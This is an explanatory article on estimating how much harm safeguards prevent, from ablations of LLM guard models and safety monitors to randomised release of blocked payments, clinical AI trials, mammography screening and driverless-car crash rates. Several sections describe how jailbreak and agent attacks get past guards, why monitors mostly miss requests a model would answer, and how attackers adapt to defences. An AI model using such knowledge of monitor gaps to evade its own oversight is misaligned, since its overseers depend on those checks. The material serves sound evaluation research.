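Engineers can measure what a safeguard contributes by sending the same harmful requests through a system twice, once with the safeguard and once without it, and attributing the difference in results to the safeguard. Researchers call this an ablation. It comes close to observing both potential outcomes, Y(0) and Y(1), for a single case. Nobody can do this with a person's life, for example by replaying a month to find out whether he would have paid a scammer without ChatGPT's warning. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model can answer the same request differently on different runs. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, 6.3% of answers changed on a rerun, even with the model's deliberate randomness switched off.

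*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports a small test of this kind on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Seven of 14 attacks on an unprotected agent caused harm, compared with two when a guard was in place and none when a restrictive sandbox limited what the agent could reach. In the sandbox, however, the agent completed only six of eight legitimate tasks. When the researchers then let it upload files through a controlled channel and checked what passed through, it completed all eight and no attack caused harm. The agent finished its assigned task in every attack, including the harmful ones, so a company that looked only for failed tasks would have missed the harm.

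Fourteen attacks are too few to measure the guard's effect precisely. Even if five outcomes changed and all five improved, five changes would all go in the same direction by chance about one time in 16.

### Before and after mitigation

Suppose two chatbots each give a harmful answer to 2% of test requests. Without safeguards, the first would do so for 3% and the second for 80%. The safeguards therefore prevent harmful answers to 1% of requests in the first chatbot and 78% in the second, and only the second becomes dangerous if somebody bypasses them. If a company publishes only the 2% figure, readers can't tell which kind of chatbot it sells.

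*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research organisation FAR.AI, called on companies to publish results for their models both without safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and with them ("post-mitigation"). Most companies at the time published only one. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards, while Anthropic reported the capabilities of "low-refusal" versions of Claude without defining the term. The definition matters because a version that still refuses a third of dangerous requests will make the model without safeguards look safer than it is.

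Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safeguards, so they tested chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough to pass the filters, then rewrote them as dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the questions correctly, so its refusals withheld less knowledge. This method is useful for ranking risks, but it isn't a removal test, because an exam score doesn't show how often a model would comply without its safeguards.

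The subtraction also requires everything except the safeguard to stay the same. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), attacks raised the average rate of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in an earlier version of the benchmark. The paper warns against treating the drop as evidence of safer models, because the models, prompts, attacks and evaluators had all changed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates (the share of attacks that produce a harmful answer) similarly compare unlike measurements.

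Someone must also decide which answers count as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers and ran eight evaluators on the same answers. The choice of evaluator and cutoff changed the attack success rate, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust.

### Separating the guard's blocks from the model's refusals

Suppose a company tests a guard model on 200 harmful requests, and the guard blocks 100. The engineers then send all 200 straight to the underlying model, which refuses 150, including 90 of the 100 that the guard blocked.

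| | Model would refuse | Model would answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard blocks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Guard lets through | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The company's log records 100 blocks by the guard. But without the guard, the system would give 50 harmful answers instead of 40, so the guard prevents ten of them. It lowers the attack success rate from 25% to 20%.

Withholding ten harmful answers does not mean that ten harms were prevented, because not everyone who gets an answer goes on to do the harm. The removal test supplies only part of s, the chance of success in the accounting formula: 10% of the blocked requests would have got an answer. If one in five people with such an answer went on to do the harm, s would be 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, the value assumed earlier. The one-in-five figure is still a guess, because the requests in these tests usually come from a published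 list and the researchers who send them don't use the answers to commit fraud.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* points out that anyone running such a test can separate the guard's blocks from the model's refusals without extra work. When the guard blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never sees the request. Any response that exactly matches this message is therefore a block by the guard, and all other refusals are the model's. The paper's experiments kept the guard, the two underlying models and the harmful requests the same, and varied what the guard could read.

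| What the guard could read | Guard's blocks per 100 | Model's refusals per 100 | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful request | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| What the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the attack | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

All three settings would have the same description in a typical results table. The last can occur only in a test, because a real attacker would not supply the plain request.

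These shares describe the system's refusals, not the harm it prevents. In the worked example, the guard produces 100 of the system's 160 refusals, or 62.5%, but removing it would add only ten harmful answers. To measure the guard's effect, the researchers also ran the models without it. When the guard read what the attacker sent, it blocked 28 to 30 requests per 100, but attack success fell by only 9 to 20 percentage points. Without the guard, the model would have refused many of the other blocked requests or given a harmless answer. When the guard read the plain request, attack success fell by 38 to 59 points, which overstates the realistic benefit by a factor of roughly three to six. For another defence, the largest measured benefit fell from 63 points to 3 when the researchers gave it only what an attacker would send.

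A guard that blocks nothing can look almost as good as one that works if the model behind it already refuses most harmful requests. In front of one such model, 100 of 100 responses were refusals with one guard and 91 of 100 with another. The first guard produced 99 of its 100 refusals, but the model itself produced all 91 of the others, because the second guard could not read any part of the harmful requests. In front of a model that readily answered such requests, the first guard cut attack success from 60% to 2%, while guards with the second one's limitation left it at about 60%. A company relying on the second guard could lose nearly all its protection by switching to a different model.

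*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) found the same misplaced credit in biology assistants. The model provider's own safeguard contributed 55.3 points to a system's ability to separate hazardous requests from legitimate ones. The two added controllers, which had seemed to improve that ability, contributed −4.3 and 0.0 points.

### Recall on requests the model would answer

Developers usually judge a guard by its recall on a list of harmful requests. The guard in the worked example catches 100 of 200, so its recall is 50%. A second guard with the same recall might catch all 50 requests that the model would answer, plus 50 that it would refuse, and so eliminate harmful answers. A third might catch 100 that the model would refuse anyway, and so prevent no harmful answers. The three guards differ in their recall on the requests the model would answer, which is 20% (10 of 50) for the first, 100%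 for the second and zero for the third.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* measured this for seven monitors (guard models and tools that read the underlying model's internal activity). Karne, the paper's author, set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts and tested it on 647 harmful requests, each in three versions with the same intent. Most monitors were worst at catching the version that the model answered most often. The table gives the results for that version, which the model answered for 340 of the 647 requests.

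| Monitor | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones. The probes and Latent Guard, which read the model's internal activity, had the highest recall on refused requests, but gpt-oss-safeguard caught more than twice as many answered requests as they did. The model would have answered only about 14 of the roughly 94 requests that Llama Guard 3 flagged.

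Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once in eight tries. This suits an attacker who keeps asking, but it overstates how often someone who asks once would get an answer. If the model complies with a request one time in eight, blocking one attempt has a one-in-eight chance of withholding an answer, so neither column of the worked example fits that request exactly.

Engineers can use recall on answered requests to improve a guard as well as to judge it. Retraining Qwen3Guard on several versions of the same requests, both harmful and harmless, raised its recall from 24% to 89% on new requests that the model would answer. It also raised the false alarm rate from 0.4% to 9% on harmless questions containing alarming words, which recall does not measure.

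### How much the layers overlap

Developers add layers hoping that one will catch what another misses. In the worked example, the guard misses 50% of requests and the model answers 25%. If the two failed independently, both would fail on 12.5% of requests, producing 25 harmful answers to 200 requests. The example has 40 because the guard tends to miss the requests that the model answers.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the general formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that get past each layer, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

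share past both = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

In the example, ρ is about 0.35, which raises the share of attacks that get past both the model and the guard from 12.5% to 20%. Even with this correlation, adding the guard reduces attack success by p₁ × (1 − the share of attacks past the model that also get past the guard), or 0.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 5 percentage points.

The formula assumes that both layers receive the same request, but researchers often test each layer with attacks tailored to it. Such tests show whether an attacker can reach the same harmful goals past each layer, not whether one request would get past both. Developers need to test the assembled system separately, because an early layer can change what later layers receive, and neither result predicts how the whole system will respond to an attack.

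*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven safeguards on Vicuna, an older open-weight model. The guard model cut attack success from 74% to 3%. Another safeguard cut it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. Excluding pairs that included the guard model, the correlations between safeguards' failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two separate runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a similar correlation, 0.62, largely because some harmful goals were easier to reach than others. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any pair of safeguards shared a weakness beyond that.

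Estimates that combined the safeguards' separate results understated both how many attacks would succeed against the whole system and how often it would falsely refuse. They predicted a false-refusal rate of 60%, but the assembled system's rate was 83%.

Karne found that stacking monitors helped little. Of 344 requests that the model refused in one version but answered in another, the best single monitor missed 153 while flagging 1% of ordinary prompts. The best pair missed 108 but flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts, and at that rate the best single monitor missed only 116. With false alarms held at 1%, no pair that blocked whenever either monitor raised an alarm beat the best single monitor, and all seven together missed 184. Each monitor in a stack has to be less sensitive to keep total false alarms down. If the monitors tend to miss the same requests, this lets through more requests than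 the extra monitors catch.

When two safeguards would each stop an attack, removing either one alone changes nothing. *JANUS* (2026), a defence system for web applications, addresses this by replaying blocked attacks. It switches off the rule that blocked an attack and runs the attack again from the same starting point. If a second rule blocks it, the system switches that off too, and continues until the attack does damage or no rule stops it. This reveals backup rules that a normal log would not show. The method assumes that switching off a rule doesn't change the path the attack takes. If a replay ends with neither a block nor any damage, the system treats the remaining rules' effects as unknown.

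### One success and many failures

Even a thousand failed attacks don't prove that a system has no gaps. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains why with two symbols from logic. A Σ₁ statement is a claim that something exists, such as a proof of a theorem, and one example establishes it. A Π₁ statement is a claim that something holds in every case. "No attack gets through" is a Π₁ statement, so one successful attack refutes it, and only a proof that covers every possible attack could establish it.

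The paper's example of a security failure is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing agents in an isolated environment with the usual safeguards switched off. A test that removes safeguards can therefore cause some of the harm it is meant to measure.

A series of failed attacks still puts an upper limit on how often similar attacks would succeed, just as a sample of answers in which reviewers find nothing harmful puts one on the rate of harmful answers. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes 456 runs of AI agents on 114 tasks in which the agents never broke a particular rule. Repeated runs of one task are too alike to count separately, so the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/114), or about 2.6%. Treating all 456 runs as independent would lower the limit to 0.66%.

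The limit applies only to tasks like those in the test, and attackers look for different ones. *The Same Zero* (2026) shows that two defences can both score 0% for attack success while offering different guarantees. Attack success against one such defence rose from 0% to 8.8% once some of the records it relied on were no longer trustworthy. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the guard model let through 3% of one kind of attack but 19% of a second kind, even though the second kind of attacker had about a thirtieth of the search budget.

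Attackers also learn from each repair. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) had AI agents attack and defend software in continuing sessions. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker, which could read each change, won 115 of them. The rounds were not independent, and someone attacking a chatbot can't usually read its filter's code. But a test that replays a fixed list of old attacks gives the attacker no chance to respond, so it can overstate how long a new safeguard will work. Some evaluators therefore measure how long a skilled attacker needs to defeat a safeguard instead of how many listed attacks it stops.

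## Randomised experiments on blocked cases and caught errors

When a payment company blocks a payment, it never learns whether the payment was fraudulent. The owner of a stolen card would probably notice and dispute a fraudulent charge, but a blocked payment leaves no charge to dispute. The company therefore sees outcomes only for the payments it allowed, a problem called selective labels. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general form of the problem, in which the data available for judging a new way of making decisions come from the old way. It arises in courts, hospitals and banks.

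Fraud researchers still have to work with such data. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests an AI agent on 16,140 payments that earlier filters had allowed, 813 of them fraudulent. The agent's recall shows what it would add to those filters, which helps a company decide whether to adopt it. Recall can't show how much fraud the filters prevent, because the data include no payments that they blocked.

Selective labels also harm the training of the next model. Senthil Nathan, in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, explains that a model trained only on allowed payments sees too little fraud and can "forget" how to detect the kinds its predecessor was good at blocking.

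### Releasing a random sample of blocked payments

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes how the payment company Stripe measures fraud among payments that its fraud detection model would block. The model gives each payment a risk score, and in the talk's example it would block any payment that scores above 50. Stripe lets a random 5% of those payments through and waits about 60 days to see whether the cardholders dispute them, since disputes can take weeks to arrive. Each released payment had a one-in-20 chance of release, so it represents 20 payments that the model would have blocked.

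Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented figures for a million payments.

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments let through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Frauds among those let through | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight of each | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated frauds in total | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Of the 5,000 released payments, 4,000 were fraudulent, so the model's precision is 80%. Its recall is 80,000/(80,000 + 10,000), or 89%. Without the release, Stripe would know only about the 10,000 frauds it had missed and could calculate neither figure. If the released payments were independent of each other, the 95% margin of error on the 80,000 would be only about 1,100. The release let through 4,000 frauds that Stripe could have stopped, so the filter actually blocked about 76,000 frauds, not 80,000.

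In the accounting formula from the first section, B × v × s is the number of harms that the blocked attempts would have caused. A random release measures that product directly, so nobody has to guess what share of blocked payments were fraudulent or how many would have succeeded. The amounts of the released frauds would give L, the average loss. But the release can't measure m, the share of harm that moves elsewhere, or how many thieves the filter deters.

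Releasing 5% of everything is wasteful, because a payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent and Stripe learns little by letting it through. Manapat's improved version releases many payments that score just above 50 and hardly any near 100. He imagines a risk team that allows $10,000 of deliberate fraud a month and wants to spend it where the model is least sure. Each released payment then has its own weight, one divided by its chance of release:

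estimated frauds = sum of (1 / chance of release) over all fraudulent payments let through

The estimate is right on average because a fraud with a 20% chance of release enters the sum one time in five and then counts five times. The talk illustrates this with four payments that went through.

| Score | Chance of being let through | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Legitimate | 1 |
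| 45 | 100% | Fraud | 1 |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | Legitimate | 4 |
| 65 | 20% | Fraud | 5 |

With the threshold at 50, the model would block a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so its precision is 5/9, or 56%. It catches 5 of the 6 units of fraud, a recall of 83%. In the same four rows, raising the threshold to 62 would increase precision to 100% and leave recall at 83%, so Stripe would stop blocking legitimate customers without letting any more fraud through. Four payments are too few to justify a policy change, but with millions of them a company can test many thresholds and new models on one set of released payments.

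Large weights make the estimates unstable. If Stripe releases one in 10,000 of the payments with a score of 100, each released payment counts as 10,000, and Manapat reports that single payments made the company's estimates jump as they entered and left its 90-day window. Retries cause a different problem, because a thief who tries the same card ten times gets ten chances to have a payment released. Manapat therefore recommends releasing or blocking a customer's whole session.

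It is unclear how many companies still release blocked payments at random. Stripe's current guide, *Optimizing payments at scale*, does not mention the practice. It describes continuous experiments and a system that predicts the results of blocking a payment and of milder responses, such as an extra identity check, then chooses between them. Systems of this type usually keep trying different options to learn, so Stripe's may include some random releases. The guide also states that Stripe blocks fewer than 0.05% of legitimate payments, which the company could not know without estimating how many blocked payments were legitimate. Sardine, which sells fraud-detection software, lists letting a control group through as one of five ways to measure wrongful blocks.

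Insurers face a similar choice when they decide which claims to investigate. According to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), they typically pick the most suspicious claims and so may never correct a mistaken idea of what fraud looks like. The paper recommends picking claims at random, while giving the claims most likely to be fraudulent the highest chance of selection. Comparing such methods on real data would require a set of randomly investigated claims, which would probably be hard to get, according to the paper.

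Analysts can also investigate a random sample of cases without releasing them. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes letting software approve or block payments by itself only where recent random audits show that it makes few mistakes. In tests on three public datasets, which simulated the audits and assumed that fraud patterns stayed the same, this rule let the software decide 67% to 84% of cases. Deng also proves that the company must assume some limit on how fast fraud changes. Audit results arrive late, and without such a limit the same records could fit today's automated decisions being all right or all wrong. Stripe's releases have the same weakness, since the latest complete results are two months old.

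It is also unclear whether social media platforms release removed posts at random. They have less need to, because a reviewer can read a removed post and judge whether it broke the rules, though it is much harder to judge what the post would have led its readers to do.

### Silent running

A company can also run a safeguard silently, so that it records what it would have done without acting. Stripe offers a control against free-trial abuse, and businesses that have not switched it on can see which payments it would have blocked. The control provides no protection in this mode, but because all those payments go through, the business can observe the outcome of every one instead of a random 5%.

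Silent running suits a filter that blocks automatically, but it is much less informative about an alert, which prevents harm only if somebody reads it, believes it and does something useful. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that checks a clinician's notes during the visit. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who could see the tool's alerts with clinicians for whom it ran silently.

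One patient in the silent group, a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart, died after AI Consult had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. This does not show that visible alerts would have prevented the death. An infant in the group with visible alerts also died after several red ones, although this was early in the study, when alerts did not always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. About 40% of visits in the silent group ended with at least one unresolved red alert, so many deaths would follow a red alert even if the alerts were unrelated to danger. Red alerts were still somewhat informative, since reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert and in 34% of those that ended with a green one.

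At the start of the study, clinicians who could see the alerts ended about the same share of visits with an alert still red as those who could not. Their share fell to 20% only after Penda fixed technical problems, coached its clinicians and showed each of them how they ranked against colleagues. A silent run would have given much the same estimate of benefit before and after the coaching, because it records what the tool would have advised but not whether clinicians would have followed the advice. It would also have missed that visits took longer with visible alerts, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without them.

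### Trials of AI that checks clinicians' work

Penda tested whether the alerts prevented errors by randomly giving half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to them. Korom and colleagues then had 108 physicians rate the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits, without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and several authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

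A later trial at Penda followed up with patients instead of relying on their clinical notes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. Researchers telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and a panel of family doctors decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure meant the patient had come back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. The Gates Foundation funded the trial.

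The largest of these experiments is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Ordinarily, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them look for cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports how many women in each group developed an interval cancer, which is a cancer not found at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. There were 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the other (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

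| Trial | Randomly assigned (AI, no AI) | Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Effect (95% interval) | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 57 and 49 clinicians | Diagnostic errors | About 35% of visits | About 29% | 16.0% fewer (6.9 to 24.2) | Reviewers' judgement |
| Korom and colleagues | The same | Treatment errors | About 57% of visits | About 49% | 12.7% fewer (6.8 to 18.3) | Reviewers' judgement |
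| Agweyu and colleagues | 52 and 51 clinicians, with 9,347 patients analysed | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% of patients | 2.2% | Adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | Patient harm, with some errors included |
| MASAI | 105,934 women, half to each group | Interval cancer | 1.76 per 1,000 | 1.55 per 1,000 | Ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) | Patient harm |

The error rates for the first study are calculated from the reductions it reports. An odds ratio or ratio below one favours AI.

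Korom and colleagues conclude that using the tool for all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 of them and treatment errors in 29,000. Physicians judged what counted as an error by reading the visit notes, and they often disagreed. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the treatment was wrong was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The tool also encouraged clinicians to write more, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with visible alerts and 490 without. The largest reduction, 31.8%, was in history-taking errors, where good care is hardest to distinguish from good note-taking.

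Even a real error usually does no detectable harm. Reviewers in the first study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the second study. Patients' reports in the first study showed no clear benefit from the alerts either. Only about 40% of patients answered a follow-up call eight days after the visit. Of those who did, 4.3% of patients whose clinicians had no alerts were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those whose clinicians had them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

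In the later trial, reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI. The odds that they would rate a treatment plan as appropriate were 1.71 times as high with AI (95% interval 1.25 to 2.34). Yet the tool did not clearly reduce treatment failure. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, and the estimate favours AI only after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians. That adjustment may be justified, because one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the other group. If that clinic's patients tended to do badly, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

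The second trial left clinicians to use the tool as they liked, which may be part of the explanation. In the first study, before the coaching began, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, with an interval that included no effect. In the second, clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in the rest. Reviewers considered 92% of the alerts safe and appropriate.

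Some individual catches were probably still real. Njeri, a Penda clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult and says she would have missed the defect "on any other day". A trial with about 100 treatment failures in each group could easily fail to detect a benefit of a few such cases. But we can't tell from her account whether another clinician would have caught the defect a month later, and such interviews leave out the patients for whom the tool raised a false alarm.

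### What MASAI found between screenings

MASAI comes closer to measuring harm because it counts interval cancers, which are cancers that screening failed to catch, rather than relying on a reviewer's opinion. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The trial does not establish that reduction, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

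MASAI was instead designed to test whether hospitals could use AI without making screening noticeably worse. The researchers decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% just met that standard. AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI can replace much of the second radiologist's work with little or no increase in missed cancers, but weaker evidence that AI prevents cancers from being missed.

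The trial's improvement in sensitivity looks more decisive, but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening, and not from having fewer appear afterwards. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches, calculated as the number found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, so sensitivity was 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Without AI, the rates were 5.0 and 1.76, and sensitivity was 73.8%. If AI had found the extra cancers but left interval cancers at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%.

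Finding more cancers is a benefit only if the women are better off. Screening with AI found about 74 more cancers, while interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by about 11. The other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, or might never have made the women ill, in which case screening with AI exposed them to unnecessary treatment. The panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That interpretation is reasonable, but learning whether fewer women die will take much longer than two years.

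### Who goes without protection

A trial needs a group that goes without the safeguard, and this is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the safeguard works. The women in MASAI's comparison group still had two radiologists, the normal standard of care. In the first Penda study, an ethics committee required no consent from patients beyond the clinics' general form, because the clinics were introducing the tool gradually anyway. The hidden alerts are harder to defend, because the software had flagged patients as being in danger and the study's design kept those warnings from the people treating them. Withholding a safeguard becomes harder to justify as the evidence that it works grows stronger, so the most successful safeguards can become the hardest to keep measuring.

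Trials also rely on one participant's treatment not affecting another's outcome. At Penda, clinicians from both groups worked in the same buildings, and one with access to the tool noticed a "ripple effect on non users of AI". The first study's rollout ended four days before the second trial began, so some clinicians in the second trial's comparison group may already have learned from the tool. A configuration error also briefly gave some clinicians in that group access to it. All of this makes the groups more alike, so the tool looks less useful than it is.

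Experiments involving criminals can have the opposite error and overstate the harm prevented. Suppose two equal groups of shops each suffer 100 frauds a month, and a payment company gives one group a filter that stops all of them. Half the thieves who targeted those shops give up, and the other half move to the unprotected shops, which now suffer 150 frauds a month. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of 150 frauds prevented, but the total has fallen only from 200 to 150, so the filter has prevented 50. Assigning whole cities or countries instead of single shops would reduce this error but leave far fewer units to compare.

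### How many people a trial needs

For rare harms, size is usually the main obstacle. If a harm strikes a share p₁ of people without a safeguard and p₂ with it, the standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a harm that strikes 1 person in 10,000 and a safeguard that halves it, p₁ is 0.0001 and p₂ is 0.00005. The sum in brackets is about 0.00015 and the squared difference is 0.0000000025, so

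n ≈ 7.85 × 0.00015 / 0.0000000025 ≈ 470,000

The trial would need 940,000 people in all. The harm would affect about 47 people in the group without the safeguard and 23 or 24 in the group with it. Detecting a halving of any rare harm takes about 47 cases in the group without the safeguard, so a harm half as common needs a trial twice as large.

| Harm without the safeguard | People per group to detect a halving | People per group to detect a fall of a quarter |
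|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 2.2 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 47 million | 220 million |

These numbers hold only if people's outcomes are independent. Patients who share a clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so Agweyu and colleagues planned for a sample 1.5 times as large.

The researchers designed their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic. If AI Consult reduced treatment failures by the same 12.7% as it reduced treatment errors in the first study, the rate would fall from 2% to about 1.75%. Detecting that would take about 45,000 patients per group, nearly ten times as many as the trial had, even before adjusting for patients sharing clinicians, so the two Penda results are compatible. The researchers estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients for rarer outcomes such as hospital admission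 and death, of which theirs recorded 14 with AI and 17 without.

A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users could easily put 470,000 of them in each group, but it would have difficulty finding out what happened to them. Stripe routinely receives cardholders' disputes, but a chatbot company may never hear that somebody used its chatbot's answer to poison a relative.

### Why random release is unacceptable for catastrophic misuse

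Stripe can calculate the cost of the frauds it lets through and refund the victims. If an AI company released a random 5% of the requests about biological weapons that its filter blocks, the possible harm would not be limited in this way, and it would fall on people who had never agreed to take part. Someone who learned of the policy could also abuse it, since sending 20 separate requests would give them a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Releasing or blocking all of a user's requests together would not help much, because a determined attacker can open more accounts.

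The company would also learn almost nothing from the experiment. Suppose the filter blocks 100,000 such requests in a year and exactly one comes from a person who would use the answer to kill thousands. If the company releases 5% of the requests, there is a 95% chance that this one stays blocked. The released requests then do no harm, and the company estimates that its filter prevented nothing. There is a 5% chance that the request gets through, thousands of people die, and the company estimates that its filter would have prevented 20 such attacks without the release. These estimates average to one, which is correct, but the company would not get the right answer in any single year.

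## Comparisons of accident and death rates with and without the system

When nobody can assign a safeguard at random, researchers can still compare people or places that have it with others that don't. They take the rate of harm in the comparison group, work out how many harms the protected group would have suffered at that rate, and subtract the harms it did suffer:

prevented harms = (comparison group's rate × protected group's exposure) − harms observed

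Exposure is the quantity in the rate's denominator, such as miles driven. The prevented fraction is the number of harms prevented divided by the number expected without the system.

The main danger is confounding, where something other than the safeguard differs between the groups and also affects the harm. If a company sends out its driverless cars only in dry weather, they may crash less often than human drivers even if the software drives no better. Random assignment tends to even out such differences in large groups. Without it, researchers have to find and adjust for each difference, and they can't adjust for those that nobody recorded.

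Difference-in-differences compares how much rates change with and without the system, instead of comparing the rates themselves. Suppose frauds fall from 200 to 150 a month in a city whose banks adopt an AI fraud detector, and from 180 to 170 in a city whose banks don't. The estimate is 50 − 10 = 40 frauds prevented a month. This removes any fixed difference between the cities, but it assumes that frauds would have changed by the same amount in both without the detector.

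An interrupted time series needs data from only one city. The analyst fits a trend to the months before the change and extends it. If there were 200 frauds a month when the detector was introduced, and the count had been falling by two each month, the trend would reach 176 after a year. A count of 150 would then suggest that the detector prevented 26 frauds that month. But this estimate also includes the effect of anything else that changed at the same time, including record keeping. In June 2025, for example, the US road safety regulator raised the threshold for reporting crashes that involve automated cars. A time series of all reported crashes would show a drop even if the cars drove as before.

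### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Driverless cars have the most fully measured harm rate of any AI system. The regulator requires companies to report their crashes, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, also publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares its total with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

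| Outcome of crash | Human rate per million miles | Expected crashes | Waymo's crashes | Crashes avoided | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 841 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 357 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 55 | 95% (85 to 99) |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's rates and percentages. The intervals are calculated from those counts and treat the human crash rate as exact. Using an earlier version of these results, Waymo estimated that its cars, driving 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

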